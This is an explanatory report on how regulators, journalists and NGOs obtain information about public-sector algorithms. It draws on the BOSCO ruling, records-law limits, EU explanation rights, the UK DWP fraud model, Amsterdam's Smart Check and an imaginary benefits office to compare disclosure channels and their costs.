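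The Spanish case concerned BOSCO, a program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that investigates public bodies, wanted to know whether the program followed the law. The court record in the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), from Spain's Supreme Court, gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2018 | Civio complains to Spain's transparency council |
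| February 2019 | The council grants access to the specification and test results, but not the source code |
| December 2021 | A court upholds the refusal |
| April 2024 | The National High Court rejects Civio's appeal |
| November 2024 | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case |
| September 2025 | The Supreme Court rules that Civio must get the source code |

The process took almost seven years from complaint to judgment. In the meantime, the partial release helped Civio report in 2019 that the program was rejecting some people who were entitled to the discount, including some widowed pensioners.

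The Tribunal Supremo treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against public bodies, not just a principle of good administration. Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, sees the ruling as consolidating the idea of algorithmic transparency in Spain. But the ruling does not open the source code of every public program. The court held that understanding an automated decision may sometimes require the source code, and it weighed the objections in this case.

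Source code also reveals more about BOSCO than it would about many AI systems, because BOSCO applies fixed rules that a programmer can check line by line against the legal conditions. Rotterdam's code showed how the city had trained its model, but the scores depended on 500 decision trees in the trained model, which was a separate file. A journalist who requests only the source code of a machine-learning system may therefore be unable to calculate any scores, even after winning in court.

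### Where records laws stop

Public-records laws seldom apply to private firms. Even when a public body uses an AI system, the company that supplied it may hold the important documents or claim to own them.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, requested records about Fraudcaster, a tool that looks for benefits fraud. Some agencies released their contracts, which required the supplier to provide validation tests, but when the group asked for the test results, agencies refused or said they were proprietary. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that other agencies never replied, which is illegal. Feathers knew of no US request that had succeeded as well as the one in Rotterdam, so the Rotterdam case shows what a cooperative city can release and should not be taken as typical.

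Lawsuits can uncover more information because a court can order the other side to produce evidence, but someone must first be harmed, find a lawyer and sue. In Michigan, most of what lawyers learned about MiDAS, a system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, came from lawsuits. Ten years after its launch, one of the lawyers still did not know whether they had seen the actual algorithm. In Idaho, the state claimed that a formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret, but a federal court made it disclose the formula to the people suing.

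Governments also keep their own rules for AI secret, such as the Trump administration's voluntary framework for testing top models before release. In September 2026, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The administration was still refusing in November, according to The Information.

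The secrecy matters more because the framework is voluntary. A law would be public, so people could compare officials' actions with its requirements. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats developers alike or what it does with a bad test result. The US Freedom of Information Act covers agencies such as the Commerce Department, which does some of the testing, but not the president's closest advisers. Requesters can sue an agency that refuses, but the models the document covered may be obsolete by the time they get it.

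### Are the reasons for refusing any good?

The trade-secret objection has three premises:

1. The information is valuable because competitors do not have it.
2. Giving it to the requester would give it to competitors.
3. The company's loss would outweigh the benefit of disclosure.

The first is often true of a frontier developer's training methods. It is much weaker for BOSCO, because the Spanish government does not sell it and its rules are already in published law. It is also doubtful for some of the information that suppliers withhold. Disclosing that a fraud model is wrong in half of its cases might damage the supplier's reputation and lose it customers, but it would reveal little that a rival could use.

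The second premise is true of most public-records releases, because the requester can publish the documents, but not of cases where a regulator or judge receives documents in confidence.

US federal law often doesn't require agencies to weigh the public interest in disclosure against a company's interest in secrecy. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, an agency can withhold commercial information that a company keeps private and supplied on a promise of confidentiality, without showing that release would cause substantial competitive harm. European courts have been more willing to weigh the two interests.

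Privacy is a good reason to withhold individual records. Even without a name, 315 facts about a Rotterdam resident could identify them to a neighbour. But code contains no claimants' records, and neither does a table of how many investigations found nothing in each group. Rotterdam could have given the reporters such a table without the underlying records, merging groups so small that a figure might identify someone.

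The Spanish government's most detailed objection was about security. A senior official from the ministry that ran BOSCO testified that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach connected databases, which held details of people's taxes, disabilities and experience of domestic violence. The lower courts found this decisive. The official worked for the government that was resisting disclosure, but the risk is real, particularly now that AI agents can find software flaws quickly.

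The objection also depends on secrecy being an effective defence, yet attackers can probe a running system without its code. It depends, too, on there being no safer part of the program to release. Civio had offered to accept only the part that makes the decision, which would have let it check the rules without revealing how BOSCO connects to the tax records.

The French agency raised a related objection, that people will cheat if they know how a score works. This is plausible for inputs that people control, such as when they report a change in income, but it makes little sense for age or gender. The objection is stronger for tests of AI models, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass. The US government could withhold the questions for that reason and still publish who has to be tested, how long testers get and what happens when a model fails.

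Spain's lower courts also argued that BOSCO was only a tool, and that anyone it rejected could challenge the decision. That right protects people who suspect a mistake and can afford to appeal. But if the program misapplies a rule to thousands of people, most of them will assume the computer was right.

### Disclosing less than everything

The EU Court of Justice considered a private company's claim to secrecy in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. When the customer asked the credit agency for an explanation, the agency cited trade secrecy.

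The court ruled that the agency had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. The woman in the benefits example might learn that her score of 0.81 would have been 0.72 in another district, below the 0.75 at which the office investigates.

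If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

Unlike public-records laws, this right applies to private companies, but it covers only the decision about one person at a time and is mainly limited to automated decisions. The benefits office could argue that an official made the decision. But under an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. If an official opened an investigation 29 seconds after the score appeared, that would be good evidence of heavy reliance.

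Disclosure to a judge is one of three common compromises:

| Method | Who sees the material | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to a judge or regulator | The person deciding the dispute | The decision, and anything it orders released |
| Confidential inspection | Named lawyers or experts | Their conclusions, if the terms allow it |
| Redaction | Anyone, apart from the deleted passages | Whatever remains |

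The rules for the Commission's AI cases use the second and third. When the Commission accuses a developer of a breach, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the unredacted file, sometimes only at the Commission's offices. They are not allowed to share what they read, even with their client. These rules protect the developer's ability to defend itself and don't give journalists access to the file, but a court could use a similar arrangement for an NGO's expert.

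Inspection is useful only if the expert gets enough information. When Houston teachers challenged software that rated their performance, their expert saw far more of the supplier's code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores. A federal judge noted this in 2017 when allowing part of their case to proceed. Confidentiality terms can also stop an expert from publishing the reasons for a conclusion, much as AI companies can remove evidence from outside evaluators' reports.

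Redaction can go too far, as when Feathers received a spreadsheet with every cell blacked out. The Commission's rules, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), make this harder. The Commission can require a company to justify each secrecy claim, supply a readable redacted version and briefly describe every deletion. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the document as containing no secrets. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object. Public-records laws would work better with the same rules, because a supplier that has to justify every deletion is less likely to black out a whole page.

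### What whistleblower protection adds

A legal demand works best when the person making it knows which documents exist, and often only an insider can tell them. Whistleblower laws protect insiders from retaliation, but mostly when they report to the authorities.

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These provisions do not cover engineers in other departments or disclosures to the press.

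The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has a confidential reporting tool. People who go public get the directive's protection only in limited circumstances, such as when they have already reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has acted in time, or when the public faces imminent danger.

Even a small tip could save a journalist months. If someone at a benefits office mentions that staff once compared fruitless investigations by district, the journalist can request that specific comparison, and it is much harder for the office to reply that it has no relevant documents.

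## One system seen through each channel

Suppose a benefits office scores 100,000 claimants a year for the risk of fraud, 80,000 in group A and 20,000 in group B, with half of each group in each six months. The system flags 5 percent of group A throughout the year. It flags 8 percent of group B until an update at the end of June, and 12 percent after it. Staff investigate everyone the system flags. The office is imaginary, like the smaller one in the earlier examples, and so are its figures:

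| | Group A, whole year | Group B, January–June | Group B, July–December | Group B, whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 80,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged | 4,000 (5%) | 800 (8%) | 1,200 (12%) | 2,000 (10%) |
| Fraud confirmed | 1,200 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Investigated needlessly | 2,800 (3.5%) | 600 (6%) | 1,000 (10%) | 1,600 (8%) |

After the update, the office investigated 400 more people in group B than in the previous six months and found no additional fraud. Anyone quoting the table could confuse two of group B's figures, because the share flagged before the update and the share investigated needlessly over the year are both 8 percent.

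Amsterdam chose the measure in the last row when it built Smart Check, a model for detecting welfare applications that needed investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice of measure changed which group the city's first model appeared to treat worse. When the model flagged a Dutch citizen, it was wrong 39.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for other applicants. But it flagged other applicants far more often, so it wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of them and 13.7 percent of Dutch citizens.

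### What each channel reveals

The office's impact assessment, written before launch, warns that the system may flag group B more often but gives no figure. The developer's model card gives 8 percent, a figure from the developer's own tests that is correct until the end of June.

The year-end audit reports that the system flagged 10 percent of group B, although the rate was not 10 percent in either half of the year. Suppose the system fails the audit if it flags one group more than twice as often as the other. Over the year the ratio is 10 ÷ 5, or exactly 2, so the system passes. From July onwards the ratio was 12 ÷ 5, or 2.4, so an auditor who examined the two halves separately would have failed it.

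An outsider with access to an API could submit the same 1,000 invented claimants from each group every month. If the system flags 80 of the group B cases in June and 120 in July, it must have changed, provided that it always gives the same score for the same input. Flags among real claimants could also rise because their circumstances had changed, but the invented cases stay the same. Because invented claimants cannot commit fraud, the test cannot show that the extra flags were a waste of time.

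The decision log contains everything in the table, but it doesn't record how much fraud there was among the 94,000 people the system never flagged. To estimate that, the office could investigate 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged people from each group. If it found 10 cases of fraud in each sample, or 1 percent, the system would have missed about 760 cases in group A and 180 in group B. Adding the confirmed cases gives a fraud rate of about 2.5 percent in group A and 2.9 percent in group B. That difference would be much too small to justify flagging group B twice as often. These estimates are rough, since samples of this size could easily have contained 5 cases or 17. The office would also have to investigate about 1,980 innocent people to get them.

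An incident report appears only if the event meets a threshold. If the office had to report any rise of more than 50 percent in a group's flag rate, it would not have to report the rise from 8 to 12 percent, which is exactly 50 percent.

A records request produces whatever staff wrote down. If an analyst wrote a memo in August comparing the two groups, a journalist might get it the following year. If nobody did, the office can truthfully reply that it has no such document.

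### The channels side by side

The first table applies the five comparison questions to this office.

| Channel | Who starts it? | Who controls the content? | When does it deliver? | Can outsiders check it? | Who may see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The office | The office | Before launch | Only once there are real outcomes | Anyone, if the law requires publication |
| Model card | The developer | The developer | At release | Only with query access | Anyone |
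| Audit | The office, a law or the auditor | Whoever sets the scope | After the year ends | Only with the same data | Depends on the law or contract |
| API queries | The outsider, once it has access | The outsider chooses the cases; the office runs the system | Within days | Yes, against real decisions | The tester, who can usually publish |
| Decision log | The system | The office | At once for the office; later for outsiders | Partly, against claimants' letters | The office, some regulators and, for their own entries, claimants |
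| Incident report | Whoever notices the event | The office or developer | Days or weeks after discovery | Only by investigating | Usually only a regulator |
| Records request | The requester | The office, which searches and redacts | After months or years | Partly, against other documents | The requester, who can publish |

How useful each channel is also depends on who is asking:

| Channel | Regulator | Journalist | NGO |
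|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Helps to decide what to inspect | A lead, since it shows that someone foresaw the problem | The best chance to object before launch |
| Model card | A baseline for later tests | Risky to quote as current | Shows which figures to ask for |
| Audit | Strong if the regulator can set the questions | Quotable, once the period and criterion are clear | Good evidence for a complaint, if public |
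| API queries | The quickest warning of a change | Strong, but rarely possible with a government system | The same, and an NGO is more likely to repeat the test for years |
| Decision log | The best single source | Usually available only as totals | Totals, plus entries that claimants donate |
| Incident report | Useful if the threshold covers gradual harm | Rarely available | Rarely available |
| Records request | Usually unnecessary, because it can demand documents | Often the main source | Often the main source, with the option of going to court |

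### A real model seen through several channels

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag possible fraud when people ask for an advance on their first payment of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. A member of staff decides every flagged request.

DWP's published fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers the year to March 2025. The model was 2.27 times as likely to flag a request from a non-UK national as one from a UK national, and staff confirmed fraud in about the same share of flagged requests in both groups. The assessment doesn't give the share of each group that the model flagged needlessly, but if flags are 2.27 times as common for non-UK nationals and right about equally often, needless flags are also about 2.3 times as common. The ratio in the imaginary office is similar, at 8 ÷ 3.5, or about 2.3.

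DWP found "minimal concerns of discrimination", although it decided to retrain the model. It reached that finding partly because staff paid wrongly flagged people only a day later than others, at the median. This delay is a much lighter burden than the home searches in Rotterdam. But *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, by the national auditor (NAO), notes that flagged claimants were also more likely to have to find extra evidence.

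The assessment gives one figure per group for the whole year, which would hide a jump like the one in June. DWP had more frequent figures. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP was running a fairness analysis every week.

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, through a freedom-of-information request, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The analysis found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Age is the only legally protected characteristic covered in the 2025 assessment. DWP says this is because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions.

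The model's entry in the British register, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, came out in December 2025, more than three years after the model went into use. DWP withheld the version number, so outsiders cannot use the entry to tell when the model changes. It also withheld how many requests the model scores, although Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, which draws on internal documents, puts the number at almost a million a year. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counts 17 withheld fields. DWP says it withheld the details because they could help fraudsters. People can appeal when a department uses that reason to refuse a records request, but not when it leaves a register field blank.

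A regulator, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), saw much more when it visited DWP and examined classified information. The IMA protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) concludes that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards are effective, but the public cannot check either conclusion.

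The first finding is compatible with the published ratio of 2.27, because a model can flag one nationality more often without using nationality as an input. But IMA also concludes that the people it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage, which is harder to reconcile with that ratio. EU citizens may have had a lower flag rate than other non-UK nationals, or the authority may have considered a short delay too minor to count, but a journalist cannot tell which from the summary.

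### Whether to scrutinise a system before or after deployment

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes the stage a rule covers from when somebody checks compliance. A rule can cover what goes into a model before training, the trained model before deployment, or the results after deployment. A regulator can check compliance at that stage or later. For example, a ban on using nationality as an input covers the first stage, but a regulator might check it only after noticing that results differ between nationalities.

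The main example is a lender that chooses between risky lending, which gives credit to many people, and conservative lending. On an arbitrary scale, the regulator's payoff from risky lending is 5 if the economy does well and −1 if it does badly. The regulator's payoff from conservative lending is 2 either way. The lender always earns more from risky lending.

In a quarter of cases, the lender's training data show that the economy is certain to do badly. In the other three quarters, it has a two-thirds chance of doing well. The regulator would like conservative lending in the first situation and risky lending in the second, which has an expected payoff of:

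¼ × 2 + ¾ × (⅔ × 5 − ⅓ × 1) = 2.75

An inspection that compares the lender's model with its training data costs the regulator c, while observing the results of lending is free.

| Approach | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| No rule | 2 |
| Ban on risky lending | 2 |
| Heavy penalty whenever risky lending turns out badly | 2 |
| Inspection before deployment | 2.75 − c |
| Inspection only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − c/4 |

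The heavy penalty does no better than a ban because it deters the lender from risky lending even when the data are favourable. Inspecting every model before deployment beats having no rule only if the inspection cost, c, is below 0.75. Inspecting after a bad outcome is worthwhile up to a cost of 3 because it is seldom needed. The lender avoids reckless choices because an inspection would expose them, and risky lending then coincides with a bad economy in only a quarter of cases (¾ × ⅓).

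A milder penalty for bad outcomes would also achieve 2.75 in this example, without any inspection. Gillis and colleagues point out that this might not work if bad data still left some chance of a good economy and the lender's losses were limited.

The paper concludes that checking results may be enough when the training data closely resemble real conditions and penalties work. Inspecting the model is more useful when conditions are uncertain, and should happen before deployment if the regulator has little power to punish afterwards. Simple rules about inputs make sense when inspection is very expensive or the regulator objects to the input itself.

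The case for waiting is weaker for a benefits office than for a lender. The office has no profits to lose, and in some EU countries it might not face a fine. Bad loans also show up in a lender's accounts, but needless investigations in group B show up only if somebody compares the groups.

But a test before deployment can also be wrong, as Amsterdam found. The city's first model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as others. The city adjusted the training data, and the gap nearly disappeared in tests. The city stated in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

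From June to August 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations without being much better at finding applications that deserved one, and the city dropped it. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal, though the training data differed greatly from real applications. More than half of the training cases counted as worth investigating, while the city's ordinary process flagged about 7 percent of people.

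In the invented example, a check before launch in January would have missed the problem because the model changed in June. Testing the update before installing it could have prevented all 400 extra investigations. Monthly monitoring would have revealed the jump at the end of July, after about 67 of them, and a year-end audit would have revealed it only after all 400. How often the office checks matters a great deal here, but Gillis and colleagues leave that out of their model.

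### Combinations that cover each other's gaps

The easiest improvement would be for the office to publish a monthly table, which it could produce from its log, showing the system's version and, for each group, the numbers of claimants, flags and confirmed frauds. The table would reveal the jump in early August, although the counts of confirmed frauds would come later because investigations take time.

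Outsiders could not check such a table by themselves, but a fixed set of test cases would help. If both the table and the test cases show a jump in July, the system has probably changed. If only the table does, the claimants may have changed instead. If only the test cases do, either the test cases don't resemble real claimants or the table is wrong, and a regulator should compare the table with the log.

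An impact assessment is more useful if it sets a limit that triggers an incident report. The office could promise before launch to report any month in which the system flags one group more than twice as often as the other. July's ratio of 2.4 would then require a report, and the office would not have to decide whether a gradual harm counted as an incident.

Neither the table nor the test queries show missed fraud, so the office would also need to check a random sample of people the system did not flag. DWP sends staff a random sample of requests that its model rates as low-risk. It uses the results to report that the model is about three times as effective as random selection, but the published assessment does not give the amount of missed fraud in each group.

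Journalists and NGOs rarely get individual log entries, for good privacy reasons. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how reporters worked around this in Amsterdam by sending their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The analysis took eight months and relied on the city's honesty. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the totals largely matched unpublished internal reports that the reporters had seen. A regulator could provide a stronger check by rerunning a few of the tests itself.

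Combining channels does not help if they all lack the same data. If an office never records ethnicity, nobody can use its model card, audit or log to compare ethnic groups. According to Trendall, Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Test queries can partly get around this, because a tester can vary details associated with ethnicity, such as an address.

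### What disclosure costs, and who pays

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) adopted rules in 2025 on risk assessments, automated decisions and cybersecurity audits. Its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that a typical business will spend between $6,058 and $65,312 initially, then $20,431 a year. The agency expects to spend $44,625 once on web forms and $129,035 on continuing work. Its costs are low partly because businesses send it certificates and shortened assessments, and reading or checking full assessments would cost far more.

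The estimated total cost to businesses is about $4.8 billion over ten years. The estimate was $9.7 billion before the regulator narrowed the rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). Both totals include cybersecurity audits, so they overstate the cost of telling outsiders about AI. But the official allowance for a risk assessment, 120 hours in the first year and 18 to 36 hours a year after that, may be too low. In AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, two of the chatbots asked to play compliance officers projected 400 to 580 hours for the first year. That is weak evidence, but AEI also warns that compliance estimates in general are unreliable.

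When organisations disclose little, the people investigating their AI systems spend more time and money. For the Rotterdam investigation, Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries, and some authorities, notably in Ireland, charged fees. Amnesty's research on Danish welfare algorithms ran from May 2022 to April 2024, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, and a contractor still declined to answer some of its questions, citing confidentiality.

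Publishing more at the start can save both sides money. The British government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* says a register entry can answer questions that departments would otherwise receive as records requests. The form, DSIT's *Algorithmic transparency template* (2021), has a short summary for the general public and a longer part for specialists such as journalists and researchers. There is no saving if the department leaves the important fields blank.

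For the imaginary office, the main combinations would cost roughly this:

| Combination | What it adds | Cost to the office | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment with a limit that triggers a report | Prompt notice of the jump | A monthly calculation | Low |
| Monthly table and fixed test queries | The jump, and whether the system caused it | A few days of staff time a month; a secure test interface | 2,000 queries a month and someone to design the cases |
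| Decision log and random checks | Needless investigations and missed fraud | About 2,000 extra investigations, which also burden claimants | Low for totals; high for a regulator that inspects entries |
| Records request and donated letters | Internal warnings, and a check on individual entries | Searching and redacting | Months of work, sometimes with fees |
| Outsiders' tests run by the office | Answers to questions the office did not ask | Staff time over several months | Data skills and months of work |

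Whether these costs are reasonable depends partly on what the system is worth. Trendall reports that DWP's model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, and that the department did not say whether this exceeded its cost. DWP's letter to MPs about the model's effectiveness is dated 10 July 2026, but it did not become public until 3 September, as the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Before arguing that monitoring is too expensive, an office should publish what its system costs and saves.
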